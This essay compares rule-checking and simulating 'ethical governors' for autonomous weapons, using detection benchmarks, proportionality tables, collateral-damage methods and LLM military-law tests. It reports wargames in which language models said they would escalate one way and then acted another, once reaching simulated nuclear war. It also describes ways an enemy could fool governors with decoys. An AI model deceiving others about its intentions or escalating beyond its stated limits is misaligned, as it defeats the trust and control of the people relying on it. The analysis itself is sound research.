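Recent public tests mostly measure something easier than telling fighters from civilians. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested eight families of off-the-shelf detectors on 3,316 video frames from military sites in France and Norway. The software only had to find people and vehicles. The best model scored 29.3% on average precision, which rewards finding more objects and raising fewer false alarms. On a stricter version of the measure, no model scored above 10% for small objects filmed from the air, although most did fairly well on people who filled a large part of the picture.

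These scores understate what a purpose-built system could do. The models had no training on military images, and they lost marks for errors such as drawing a box around a tank without its barrel. Liezenga and colleagues also did not test vision-language models, which they suggest for future work. However, the researchers put tanks and family cars in the same class and did not test whether the models could tell if a person was a fighter.

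Other military image collections have finer labels, but these do not indicate legal status either. *AutoDetect* (2025) uses 1,456 images with three labels: civilian car, military truck and military tank. A model with a perfect score on these images would still label a pickup full of fighters as a civilian car. *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* (2026) uses 1,700 drone images with labels such as artillery.

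Language models still make mistakes when they work from written descriptions, which remove the problem of vision. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026) had models classify events in Nigeria and Cameroon as either battles or violence against civilians. Llama, a general-purpose model, labelled 6.11% of battles in one country and 10.32% in the other as attacks on civilians. In a weapon, this error would be safer than the reverse because it treats fighters as civilians. A model specialised for conflict data had almost no bias, which makes it better for compiling statistics, but a weapon's designer might prefer Llama's bias.

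Protective emblems should be the easiest case. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) shows a standard detector finding the markings on the tents and trucks of a mobile military hospital. It rates such tasks, including the recognition of basic signs of surrender, as "from easy to difficult, but not impossible". Yet according to Just Security, the Pentagon has no specific requirement that targeting algorithms recognise aid workers. Just Security proposes a pass/fail test in which an algorithm must not recommend a strike when an emblem is present. Either governor could use a detector that passed. Arkin's would need one more predicate, and a simulating governor would need one more label in its internal model.

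A human supervisor might catch some of the remaining errors. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues showed Australian officer cadets video clips and asked them to decide whether to shoot. In one series, a person in military or civilian clothes emerged from a cabin with a rifle or a camera, and the screen showed a correct label, a wrong label or none. The cadets knew that armed civilians lived in the area and that they could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. The labels made no significant difference in either the first round, with 54 cadets, or the second, with 27.

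Wrong labels did not mislead the cadets, which is reassuring, but these were simple scenes that they could judge by eye. An operator looking at a few blurred pixels from a drone has less evidence to check the label against, and may have less time. *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) cites reports that some Israeli soldiers had only 20 seconds to validate a target from a list of 37,000.

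Shoker and Dorsey call the public evidence that AI reduces civilian casualties poor and contested. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing surveillance footage with AI, made targeting more accurate. The investigation, whose Airwars version is titled *Maven's dawn*, covered Maven's early use in Somalia. Civilian deaths rose, but the software may not have been the cause, because President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia in 2017, shortly before Maven began. Maven assisted human analysts and was not an autonomous weapon, but either governor design would depend on the same kind of detections.

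## Which design better judges whether civilian harm is excessive?

Proportionality compares expected civilian harm with anticipated military advantage, so a governor of either design must forecast both. A simulation can estimate civilian harm better than a fixed circle on a map, especially when people are moving. It helps much less with forecasting military advantage, and it cannot determine how much harm is excessive.

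In *AWS compliance with the ethical principle of proportionality*, Zając (2023), a philosopher at the Polish Academy of Sciences, separates three tasks: estimating the collateral damage, assessing the military advantage and deciding whether the damage is excessive. A different person or machine can do each. Zając thinks software can estimate the damage, because that is "physics, not ethics", but he does not think it can decide what is excessive.

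### Arkin's table and search

In the last of Arkin's four checks, each target has a level of military necessity from 1 to 5, and the prototype sorts the predicted collateral damage into four bands. A table then gives the verdict:

| Military necessity | No damage | Low damage | Medium damage | High damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | Permit | Block | Block | Block |
| 2 | Permit | Permit | Block | Block |
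| 3 | Permit | Permit | Permit | Block |
| 4 | Permit | Permit | Permit | Block |
| 5 (highest) | Permit | Permit | Permit | Permit |

Arkin's group described these values as purely hypothetical, but the table shows how easily such a scheme can go wrong. Levels 3 and 4 have the same limits, so moving a target from one to the other changes nothing. At level 5 the limit disappears, because "high" damage has no upper bound. The treaty makes no such exception for valuable targets, yet the table would permit an attack on an enemy headquarters however many civilians lived next door, unless one of the governor's prohibitions blocked it.

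The prototype applies this limit to the least damaging release position it can find for the most effective weapon. If even that damage exceeds the limit, or every position violates a prohibition, the prototype switches to a less effective weapon and searches again. If no weapon passes, the governor blocks the attack.

The damage estimates come from a table of weapon data, which Arkin's group also made up. These are the entries for a convoy of two to four vehicles:

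| Weapon | Effectiveness | Radius for enemy casualties | Radius for civilian casualties | Radius for structural damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 10 ft | 20 ft | 10 ft |
| GBU-12 bomb | 90% | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

In the group's second demonstration, a simulated drone with four Hellfires and two GBU-12s finds an enemy convoy. A hospital is close by to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north, and a parked taxi with people in it to the south. An order to attack convoys satisfies the obligation check. The targets in this area have a military necessity rating of only 2, so the table permits low damage at most.

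The search starts with the bomb and discards positions from which the blast would damage the hospital, because a prohibition protects hospitals. No prohibition protects the apartment building, but damaging it would exceed the limit for a level 2 target. The search then finds a position that spares both buildings, and the governor permits the attack even though it may kill the people in the taxi.

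Because the algorithm accepts the first weapon that passes, it never compares the bomb with the missiles. A Hellfire endangers civilians only within 20 feet, so it might have spared the taxi. If each missile has an independent 20% chance of destroying the convoy, firing all four gives a chance of 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. The treaty requires attackers to choose weapons with a view to minimising civilian harm, and an officer might well prefer a 59% chance with nobody hurt in the taxi to a 90% chance with several dead. A governor that ranked every weapon together could compare those options, but it would need a figure for how many civilian lives the extra 31 percentage points were worth.

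### A taxi and a bus

The taxi in Arkin's scenario was parked. Moving traffic makes the estimate harder. Suppose a GBU-12 will land 20 seconds after the governor's check, and the civilian casualty radius is the hypothetical 2,000 feet. A taxi is driving away from the convoy and a bus is driving towards it, both at 44 feet per second (30 miles per hour). Each covers 20 × 44 = 880 feet before the bomb lands.

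| | Distance at the check | Distance at impact | Inside the radius at impact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 1,500 ft | 1,500 + 880 = 2,380 ft | No |
| Bus | 2,600 ft | 2,600 − 880 = 1,720 ft | Yes |

A static estimate wrongly counts the taxi and misses the bus. If the taxi carries 2 people and the bus carries 30, the governor approves the attack based on an estimate of 2 people endangered, when the attack actually endangers 30.

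A simulation would detect this, and it could also suggest a better time. The taxi leaves the circle after about 11.4 seconds and the bus enters it after about 13.6, so a weapon that landed in between would hit neither, but that gap is very narrow. If the convoy is parked and the bus continues past it on a straight road, the bus leaves the far side of the circle after about 105 seconds. The governor could wait 85 seconds and then release the bomb, provided no other traffic had arrived.

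All of this depends on what the bus driver does. The bus reaches the circle in time only if it averages more than 30 feet per second, so one red light could keep it out. A simulating governor could run the scene many times, varying the driver's behaviour. If the bus stopped in 40% of the runs, an average of 18 of its 30 passengers (0.6 × 30) would be in danger. This average is useful because the legal test is expected harm, but the governor would need a basis for the 40% figure.

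A rule-checking governor could reduce the problem without any simulation. Its designers could add 880 feet to the radius, so that the governor counted everyone who might drive into the circle before impact. The count would then include the bus, but also the taxi, which is in no danger. The larger circle has about twice the area, so the governor would block more lawful attacks. The wider radius may still be worth using when nobody can predict the traffic.

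### How American analysts estimate the damage

The US armed forces estimate collateral damage with a standard method, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out in an edition that the military has since replaced. The syllabus for a five-day analysts' course from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) cites an edition from July 2024. The 2015 method comes down to five questions:

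1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected objects or serious environmental hazards within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Would another weapon, or another way of using this one, spare them and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack probably cause?
5. Would the harm be excessive in relation to the expected advantage, and does a higher commander need to decide?

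Analysts work through up to five levels of detail and can usually stop as soon as they find nothing protected inside the hazard area. The first level draws that area as a single circle wide enough for almost any non-nuclear weapon. Later levels use smaller circles for particular weapons and fuses. On the first three levels, the threshold for "low" risk is a 10% chance of serious wounds to someone standing unprotected in the open.

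At the fifth level, the analysts estimate casualties with a short formula:

casualties = affected floor area × people per square foot × casualty factor

For example, if a one-storey farmhouse measures 50 by 30 feet and a quarter of its floor is inside the hazard area, the affected area is 1,500 × 0.25 = 375 square feet. If the reference table gives 8 people per 1,000 square feet at night (an invented figure), about 3 people would be in that area. The casualty factor is 1 for a building close to the blast and 0.25 for one that only the edge of the hazard area touches, so the casualty estimate is either 3 or 0.75.

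The density figures depend on the region, the time of day and the building's use. They can easily be wrong in a war, because a house that normally holds a family of five may be sheltering twenty relatives. Analysts may substitute better local information when they have it, and a simulating governor would need the same correction.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn commanders not to treat the method's results as "an exact science". The method leaves out weapon malfunctions, and it counts passing cars and pedestrians only if their presence is reasonably predictable. Analysts must consider where a moving target will be when the weapon detonates, but they might predict the convoy's position correctly and still leave the bus out of the estimate. A live simulation could improve most on current practice in cases like this.

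However, better estimates of blast and traffic would have a limited effect. According to the Joint Chiefs, feedback from operations indicates that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentifying the target, and neither design corrects that mistake.

The 2015 method also used a casualty cutoff, which commanders set for each operation. Attacks with estimates above the cutoff normally went to a higher authority for review, whereas the limits in Arkin's table determine whether an attack happens. According to Defense Daily, the Pentagon removed the cutoff from its doctrine in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told the outlet that without a cutoff, nothing forces commanders to discuss how many civilian casualties they would accept in a particular theatre. The Pentagon maintains that its estimation process is rigorous.

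Defense Daily also quotes an argument for recalibrating the method wherever it consistently overstates or understates civilian casualties. A simulation would need the same recalibration. Both require someone to find out how many people died, which is difficult when the attacker has only a drone at the scene.

### What is a convoy worth in lives?

Even with a perfect estimate that an attack would kill exactly three civilians, the governor needs some way to compare three lives with a destroyed convoy. Akay and colleagues show how much this comparison can depend on the choice of scale. They invented data for an autonomous weapon facing an enemy armoured column and compared two scenarios. Each scenario had an average score for force protection, which stood in for military advantage, and another for proportionality, where a higher score meant an attack was more likely to be permissible. The first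 scenario scored 15 for force protection and 4 for proportionality, and the second scored 8 and 10.

The overall score is a weighted sum. If *w* is the weight on proportionality, the first scenario scores 15(1 − *w*) + 4*w* and the second scores 8(1 − *w*) + 10*w*. Three automatic methods for choosing *w* gave these results:

| Weight on proportionality | First scenario | Second scenario | Preferred |
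|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 | First |
| 0.50 | 9.50 | 9.00 | First |
| 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 | Second |

The preference changes at *w* = 7/13, or about 0.54. Raising *w* from 0.50 to 0.55 would reverse the ranking, even with the same enemy and weapon.

Proportionality received a weight of 0.93 because the data differed from an expert's prediction, not because anyone believed that civilian lives matter so much. The expert first predicts how the variation in each measure will divide between the two scenarios, and the method then gives more weight to the measure on which the data differ more from the prediction. For force protection, the expert predicted a split of 70 to 30 and the data gave 74 to 26. For proportionality, the expert predicted 10 to 90 and the data gave 20 to 80. If the expert had predicted the proportionality split exactly, its weight would have been zero.

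Akay and colleagues acknowledge that variation is not the same as importance. They assume that the commander has already built importance into the scores, and that someone has found acceptable ways to measure things like proportionality. These are large assumptions for a weapon, and Akay and colleagues suggest that an autonomous system could use the same approach to decide whether to fire.

A more explicit design comes from Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023), in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*. Their system predicts the possible results of each attack, scores them for military advantage and civilian well-being, and multiplies each score by its probability. It then applies separate legal tests to the totals. The proportionality test uses a single coefficient, here called *k*. In simplified form, with *H* for expected civilian harm and *A* for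 expected advantage, an attack is excessive if:

*H* > *kA*

Suppose destroying the convoy scores 6, each civilian death scores 1, and *k* is 0.5. The limit is then 0.5 × 6 = 3 deaths. The rule is easy to read, and a lawyer could ask why *k* is 0.5.

Zurek and colleagues say that scoring the advantage and the harm is harder than balancing them. All commanders would agree that 5 civilian deaths are better than 10, but they might not agree on whether killing a health worker is worse than killing a farmer, or how much worse it is to destroy a museum than a hotel. Scoring and balancing are hard to separate, though, because whoever sets the scores also does part of the balancing. If the designers double the score for each death to 2, the limit drops to 1.5 deaths, just as it would if they halved *k*.

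Multiplying by probability also gives a certain loss of 3 lives the same score as a 1% chance of losing 300, since the expected loss is 3 in both cases. Many commanders would not consider the two equivalent. A simulating governor could report the whole range of outcomes, including the small chance of a catastrophe, which a table with one damage band for each attack does not show. But someone would have to specify for the governor how much extra weight to give the catastrophe.

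Military advantage is even harder to score because it depends on the plan. In Zając's example, one tank may matter little until it blocks the road that a general has chosen for a major offensive. If the general chooses another road, the advantage of destroying the tank falls. A blast simulation doesn't include the planned offensive. A simulation of the whole campaign might, but it would also have to predict what the enemy general will do.

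A simulation's estimate of military advantage can also depend on factors that have little to do with the target. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) simulates a human and an AI agent who spend an hour weighing the suppression of an air-defence network, without explosives, against cuts to civilian fibre-optic service. Military advantage in the model depends partly on authority, and during the run it drops sharply below zero while the predicted civilian harm stays high. The real value of disabling an air-defence network does not depend on who has authority in the planning room, so a governor that relied on this number could badly misjudge the advantage.

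### The reasonable commander

Critics of autonomous weapons often say that proportionality is a commander's judgment, which no machine can compute. Nallur concluded in 2020 that no known ethical governor could work out whether a response was proportional. Arkin's prototype did produce an answer, but only by looking it up in a table that people had filled in. Zając objects that such tables only replace one vague term with another, so officers would argue about what counts as "moderate" instead of what counts as "excessive".

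People cannot compute whether civilian harm is excessive either. Zając asks how many lives it would be worth sacrificing to save Notre Dame cathedral. Some people might say one and others ten, while a thousand seems clearly too many. He thinks it would be a sign of insanity to claim that making seven families homeless to save one life is acceptable but making eight homeless is not.

The legal test is what a reasonable commander would have decided in the circumstances, and reasonable commanders can disagree. Zając discusses an American captain who was under fire with two wounded men and fired missiles at a building he knew had a mother and child inside. The philosopher Thomas Hurka has suggested that an army should trade its soldiers' lives against those of enemy civilians at roughly one to one. By that standard, the captain's decision might be acceptable if his men would otherwise have died,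 but not if the building had held two mothers with two children each. Other philosophers and officers would choose a different ratio, and the law does not set one.

Disagreement among reasonable officers about how much civilian harm is excessive weakens the claim that machines must fail at this judgment, because a governor does not have to find an exact limit when humans cannot find one either. Suppose reasonable officers would set the limit for attacking a convoy anywhere from 2 to 10 civilian deaths. A governor with a limit of 2 would stay within all of their limits. The legal scholar Adil Haque argues that soldiers should attack only when the attack is clearly proportionate, and a governor could follow that principle by using the lowest reasonable limit. It would not attack some lawful targets, and people would still have to supply the range of reasonable limits.

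Zając proposes that a commander set the damage limit for a particular target in advance. The weapon would estimate the damage just before firing and hold fire if the estimate exceeded the limit. He thinks a machine's estimate might be less biased than that of a pilot, who may want the attack to succeed and lower the estimate to allow it. This seems right about the estimate, but the commander also wants the attack to succeed, which could bias the limit.

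A limit set in the morning can also be out of date by the afternoon. If the offensive moves to another road, the drone may accept civilian deaths to destroy a tank that no longer matters. Zając replies that a pilot who has lost radio contact may also act on old orders. That is true, but it is a reason to make the limit expire quickly. If a weak radio link remains, he suggests the weapon could send its damage estimate to the commander and wait for an answer, since a number takes much less bandwidth than video.

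For ordinary battles against a conventional army, Zając also proposes a "price tag", an acceptable amount of collateral damage for each type of military hardware. This resembles Arkin's table, with types of hardware such as tanks and trucks in place of levels of necessity. It would be quick to apply, and it may suit low-level fighting, where soldiers often know little about a target's value beyond what type of hardware it is. But a limit that seems reasonable for one attack may not seem reasonable over many. If the limit is two civilian deaths per tank, destroying 100 tanks could kill 200 civilians without any single attack exceeding it.

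A simpler solution is to use autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians to harm. Zając thinks this covers almost all air combat, most naval combat, and combat in some deserts, jungles and fortified zones. Neither governor would need to judge proportionality there, so the choice between the designs would matter less.

Zając would keep the judgment away from machines because it requires a detailed understanding of society and ethics. This argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now, because language models can discuss cathedrals, hospitals and military doctrine at length. This does not show that they can weigh these things, and not every test measures that ability. A sample question in *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a benchmark of language models' knowledge of military rules, describes an attack that would cause 15 civilian casualties for a "significant" advantage. The correct answer is that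 the harm must not be excessive and that the unit must take feasible precautions. A model can choose this answer without deciding whether 15 casualties are too many, and nobody could decide that from the question, because it does not describe the target.

Even a good limit may change how officers think. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* argues that using AI for targeting makes the law's indeterminate tests more mechanical and objective. This would make decisions more consistent and make it easier to spot a commander who gave enemy civilians' lives almost no weight. But an officer who sees that the estimate of two civilian deaths is below the limit of three may stop asking whether the attack is worth two lives. A governor could reduce that danger by showing the officer the estimate and requiring them to give a reason for the attack, but a fully autonomous weapon may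 operate without an officer to do this.

### Harm that arrives later

Bombs can also kill people far from the explosion. Zając describes an attack on a bridge that damages the power plant beside it and cuts off a city's electricity for days. Some people die of treatable illnesses because they cannot charge their phones to call an ambulance. He insists that an attacker should count such foreseeable deaths, though he notes that some lawyers may read current law differently. Zurek and colleagues also include foreseeable indirect effects in their measure of civilian harm.

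Arkin's prototype drew its circles around the point of impact, so it would have missed these deaths. The American casualty formula has the same weakness, because it counts people inside the hazard area. Analysts get specialist forecasts for chemical plumes and for floods from damaged dams, and the method protects major power lines, but it does not account for secondary explosions. If the pickup truck by the farmhouse is full of mortar shells, the blast could be much larger than the estimate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff leave it to commanders to consider that risk.

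Rules can handle some indirect harm without requiring the weapon to model the electricity grid. Power plants, waterworks and hospitals rarely move, so Zając suggests that staff store their locations in the weapon's memory and restrict attacks near them. Such a list is crude, because it protects a disused pumping station as strictly as the only one in the city. It also misses anything that nobody thought to include, such as the lorry that delivers a hospital's oxygen.

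A simulation could distinguish the two pumping stations, but it would need data on how the water and power networks connect and how soon engineers could repair them. If a hospital's generator has fuel for 24 hours and the repairs take 72, patients are in danger for the last 48 hours. A simulation that covers only the first 24 hours would leave out any deaths that result.

Extending the simulation to cover the hospital also extends the range of military gains it can predict. The law counts only a "concrete and direct" military advantage, which Zając, quoting the lawyer Yoram Dinstein, takes to mean one that is "perceptible, particular and real". A governor that simulated the next month might predict that bombing the bridge would end the war a week early and save a thousand soldiers. If its evaluation rule counted those lives, it could justify a very large number of deaths in the city. The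 designers would therefore have to let the governor look far ahead for harm to civilians while barring it from counting speculative gains, and they could not use a simulation to decide which gains are too speculative.

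## How does each design cope with situations its designers did not foresee?

Every set of rules leaves something out, such as the oxygen lorry missing from a list of protected sites. In Arkin's governor, the effect of an omission depends on whether the missing rule is an obligation or a prohibition.

### Gaps in the rules

Arkin's simulated drone had orders to attack groups of soldiers, small convoys and tanks. Suppose the enemy begins launching explosive drones from a shipping container beside a road. The perception software correctly identifies the container as an enemy weapon, and no prohibition protects it. But no obligation covers containers, so the third check fails and the drone flies on. The army has missed a lawful target, but its staff can add an order covering such containers the next morning.

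Suppose shelling has closed a hospital, and the doctors have moved their dialysis patients into a supermarket. An enemy convoy stops outside, and the drone has orders to attack convoys. The prohibitions cover hospitals and cultural sites, but the software has labelled this building a shop, so none of them blocks the attack. The collateral damage estimate could still block it, but only if the drone's data show people inside. If the data show a shop that closed hours ago, the drone may attack and hit the patients.

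The governor is therefore cautious about new kinds of target, but not about new kinds of protected place beside a familiar target.

Article 52 of Additional Protocol I defines civilian objects as everything that is not a military objective, so the supermarket is protected without appearing on any list. A programmer could copy this with a single rule against damaging anything the software has not positively identified as military. That rule would save the patients, but it would also block attacks near any barn or parked car, even though the law allows some incidental damage. The designers would then have to write exceptions, which could also have gaps.

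In cases the treaty does not cover, Article 1 leaves civilians and combatants under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Nobody has proposed a plausible predicate for either.

Even the caution about new targets fails if the software gives them an existing label. Many classifiers have to choose from a fixed list of labels. If medics turn a captured armoured carrier into an ambulance, a classifier with labels only for cars, trucks and tanks may identify it as a tank with high certainty, and an order to attack tanks would then apply to the ambulance.

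### New arrangements and new kinds of thing

Vanderelst and Winfield argue that simulation copes better with novelty than association, in which a robot looks up the outcome of an action in a stored table or a trained network. Association needs less computing, but simulation can correctly predict outcomes in situations the robot has never met, because it works them out from the current scene. They add that simulation avoids the need for an exhaustive hazard analysis, in which engineers list beforehand everything that could go wrong, because the robot models hazards as they arise. Winfield told the magazine Elektor that a robot whose simulation starts from the present state of the world "should be able to cope with unknown situations" if it senses the world well enough.

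The experiments with the Nao robots support part of this claim. The ethical layer assumed that the red robot would walk straight to whichever table was at the smaller angle from its gaze. Wherever the red robot started in the arena and however fast it walked, the layer could calculate where to intercept it without a separate rule for each starting position.

Suppose a person in that arena heads for the door. If the door is 30 degrees to the left of table A and 80 degrees from table B, the layer infers that she is going to A. If A is the dangerous table, the robot blocks her way out. It would also block an electrician who had come to repair table A and knew the risk, because the model does not represent what people know. If she walked towards a third table with a hot kettle on it, the layer would not protect her, because the only danger it included was the table that the experimenters had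 designated. The design still relied on a hazard analysis, which the experimenters had done themselves and which listed only that table.

So the simulation handles new arrangements of familiar things, but not new kinds of thing or new motives. A simulating governor on the drone could deal with a combination of convoy, bus and crosswind that no programmer had imagined. It would do no better than Arkin's governor in the supermarket case unless its internal model included the patients.

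The evaluation rule can also fail in a new situation even when the forecast is good. The ethical layer needed no new code to handle a second person, and it predicted where both people would walk. It then sent the robot to the slower walker first, which Vanderelst and Winfield had not expected.

They hope that giving machines narrow jobs will make such surprises rarer. They argue that it is easier to say what makes a good driver than what makes a good person, and they include military robots among the machines for which a limited set of rules might be enough. A factory robot's surroundings will probably stay within its job description, but an armed robot faces an enemy who benefits from forcing it into conditions its designers did not plan for.

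### Which effects of an action matter?

In 1984 the philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined a robot whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out to save the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The robot had this information but did not infer that moving the wagon would also move the bomb. Its designers then build a second robot to work out all the consequences of its actions. The bomb explodes while this robot is still deducing irrelevant ones, such as that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls.

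This is the frame problem in philosophers' broad sense of the term, the problem of how a machine can tell which effects of an action matter without examining all of them. AI researchers first met a narrower version. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* (2004), they wanted to describe an action's effects in logic without also listing the huge number of things it leaves unchanged. The current version of the entry describes the narrower problem as "more-or-less solved".

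Wu and Liu (2025), in *ProRAC*, a study of how language models reason about actions, separate it from two related problems. For a drone strike on a truck, they might look like this:

| Problem | What the machine must work out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | What stays the same | The well behind the farmhouse is still there |
| Ramification | Indirect effects | The blast cuts a power line, and the pump in the well stops |
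| Qualification | Everything the action depends on | The missile hits only if the truck stays put, smoke does not hide it, the fuse works, and so on |

Arkin's prohibitions mostly avoid all three problems. The evidence generator rebuilds its assertions from fresh data each time, so the governor never has to deduce what has stayed the same. The prohibitions test the present scene without predicting the effects of the attack, and the programmers already decided which facts matter when they chose which predicates to write. The collateral damage estimator does predict effects, but only casualties and damage to buildings, so it would not predict a dry well.

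A simulator handles the narrow frame problem well, because every object in its memory keeps its properties until something changes them. It would also have saved Dennett's first robot, since a physics engine that moves a wagon also moves whatever is on it. But designers still have to choose what to put in the internal model and which results to record. If they model the power line as a solid object and leave out the electricity, the simulation predicts that the line will fall and the pump will keep running.

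Adding electricity would fix that case but not the next one, which might involve a frightened herd of cattle or a rumour about who ordered the strike. Neither a list of predicates nor a physics engine meets "the demands of global reasoning", which Schieman includes among the difficulties that a machine must overcome to follow laws, along with the variety of rules and the shifting meanings of words.

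### Longer forecasts and learned simulators

Indirect effects often take time, so a governor has to predict further ahead to catch them, and its forecasts get worse the further ahead it predicts. Someone who walks at 1.4 metres per second can be anywhere within 14 metres after 10 seconds, an area of about 616 square metres. After a minute, the radius is 84 metres and the area is 36 times as large. Knowing the person's intended destination narrows this area, but only if they don't change it.

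A crude forecast was good enough for Winfield's e-puck because the robot made a new one every half-second. A drone can also keep updating its forecast until it fires. If the missile then takes 20 seconds to arrive and nobody can divert it, the governor has to rely on a single 20-second forecast.

Errors can also accumulate in learned world models, many of which predict one short step and then use that prediction as the starting point for the next. If each step had an independent 1% chance of a serious error, a 10-step forecast would be free of such errors about 90% of the time, and a 100-step forecast about 37% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, because real errors are not independent.

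Learned models have the advantage that nobody has to program each object, because they learn from recordings how things roll, tip and break. The correct forecast for the purple can in *World Action Planner* did show generalisation, but only a little, because the can was a familiar object in a new colour and the task was the same.

*Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions* (2025) addresses objects that were rare in training, which can corrupt a world model's predictions. The system finds the unfamiliar objects in the camera image, removes them, predicts the outcome without them, and then puts them back into the predicted images. This is sensible in a toy kitchen, where the strange object is usually irrelevant to the task. But on a battlefield, an unfamiliar object could be a makeshift ambulance, and a governor should not leave the ambulance out when it predicts the effects of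 a bomb.

### Opponents who know the design

An enemy can create unforeseen situations. Fighters who discover that a drone never fires near cemeteries can hold their meetings in one. If the drone's orders cover only convoys of two or more vehicles, they can send trucks one at a time. Arkin's interpreter always produces the same output from the same assertions, so an enemy could find the limits of its rules by sending out cheap decoys and noting which ones survive.

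Human soldiers under fixed rules of engagement have this problem too, although a commander who notices the pattern can change the orders. The law also accepts some of this disadvantage. It forbids armies to use civilians as shields, but if one does, the other side still owes those civilians protection.

A simulating governor's limits are harder to find because they depend on many quantities at once, but an enemy who knows roughly how its internal model works can manipulate the forecast. A fighter who hears a drone could walk towards a school until the governor predicts that children will be inside the blast, then turn away. If the governor predicts only 10 seconds ahead, he can prepare an attack that takes longer than that. Two decoys in equal danger might keep a rescue robot hesitating between them, as the two stand-ins did by accident in Winfield's trial.

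Both designs are also vulnerable to a worse trick, in which an enemy makes a bus full of prisoners look and move like a troop transport, waits for the drone to attack it, and publishes the video.

Learning the opponent's habits does not necessarily help. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On every turn, each model forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention, and chose an action that could differ from the announcement. Payne scored actions on a scale where 1,000 meant all-out nuclear war. In the games without a deadline, the forecasts were off by an average of 85 points for Claude Sonnet 4, 97 for GPT-5.2 and 149 for Gemini 3 Flash.

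Some forecasts in games with deadlines were disastrous. In one game, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns. On turn 18 it announced an escalation rated 350 but carried out one rated only 80. For the next turn, Gemini forecast a conventional mobilisation, citing GPT-5.2's record of doing less than it announced. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear campaign, rated 725, and a random accident built into the game raised this to 1,000. In another game, Gemini's analysis included the possibility that GPT-5.2 might be using this record to hide a real strike, but Gemini still forecast only a threat. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning, rated 950, and another accident turned it into all-out war.

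Only 12 games had deadlines, and Payne points out that their plots differed from the others, so the deadline may not fully explain the results. The games still show how a forecast based on past behaviour can fail. An opponent who knows that the forecast relies on their record can behave well until the decisive moment. A fighter could mislead a drone in the same way by unloading vegetables at the same farmhouse every day for a month and then unloading mortar shells there.

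Klincewicz (2015) argues in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, the Frame Problem and Computer Security* that an autonomous weapon would have to solve the frame problem to act sensibly in unforeseen situations. This would take complex software, which is easier to hack. If so, preparing a governor for more surprises also gives an enemy more ways to break into it. This is a bigger problem for a simulator of physics, traffic and human behaviour than for a short list of logical rules, though both need the same complicated perception software.

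### Can language models supply common sense?

If a language model were told that ambulances kept stopping at the closed supermarket and that generators were running outside, it might infer that the building was being used as a hospital, even though nobody had written a rule about shops.

Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tested something like this ability. Oka gave thirteen model set-ups ten facts about a city, such as an old café, mimosas in bloom and an apartment building close to collapse. The models had to say which facts mattered for a walk to the library, then adjust the route after a path closed. Several commercial models scored consistently high. But the test used a single puzzle, with five answers from each model, and it supplied the facts, whereas a drone's governor has to identify them itself before it can judge which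 ones matter.

Wu and Liu found that models had more trouble when they had to track what a series of actions had changed. In one planning puzzle, GPT-4o correctly answered only 45.5% of questions about the effects of actions. When it was made to update a full description of the scene after every action, the figure rose to 91.3%. Updating the description resembles running a simulation in words, so the result suggests that simulating step by step helps language models too. But people had written down what each action required and what it did, so the test did not include effects nobody had foreseen. GPT-4o is also an old model now.

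Knowing the law is a smaller obstacle. The best of the 21 models tested on *ARMOR 2025* correctly answered 95.4% of its 519 multiple-choice questions on military rules. But many of the questions identify the rule at issue, for instance by asking what "doctrine on proportionality" allows, and a system would not get this hint on a battlefield.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, removed it. They gave nine models 136 scenarios drawn from real conflicts since 1945, with the names changed, and asked each model to plan an operation as the commander. Some of the results were:

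| Model | Legal constraints it recognised | Legal constraints it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.4% | 92.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.3% | 82.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.4% | 31.0% |

An earlier version of the DeepSeek model had scored 94.8% on *ARMOR 2025*. The two tests are too different for an exact comparison, but Li and colleagues found that models broke the law mainly because they failed to detect that a constraint applied, which is again the frame problem. The models could often state the rule about hospitals but did not always detect that the plan involved a hospital.

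The smallest models, which could most easily run on a drone without a radio link, did worst. On a gaming laptop, they averaged 27 to 31 seconds per decision, and Li and colleagues took 5 seconds as a realistic limit in combat. Compressing the models made them faster, but still too slow, and cut their legal compliance to between 7.5% and 14.5%.

Missing information did not make the models cautious. Li and colleagues scored the tactical quality of each plan from 0 to 1, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.84 with complete information and 0.52 with 60% of the sentences removed. Its score fell further, to 0.48, when contradictory reports replaced 40% of the facts. Models tended to rely on whatever information was left, such as the number of troops on each side, or to believe one report and ignore the other. The sample prompt required the model to draft a detailed plan, which may have discouraged it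 from waiting or asking for more information. A governor's prompt could explicitly include those options.

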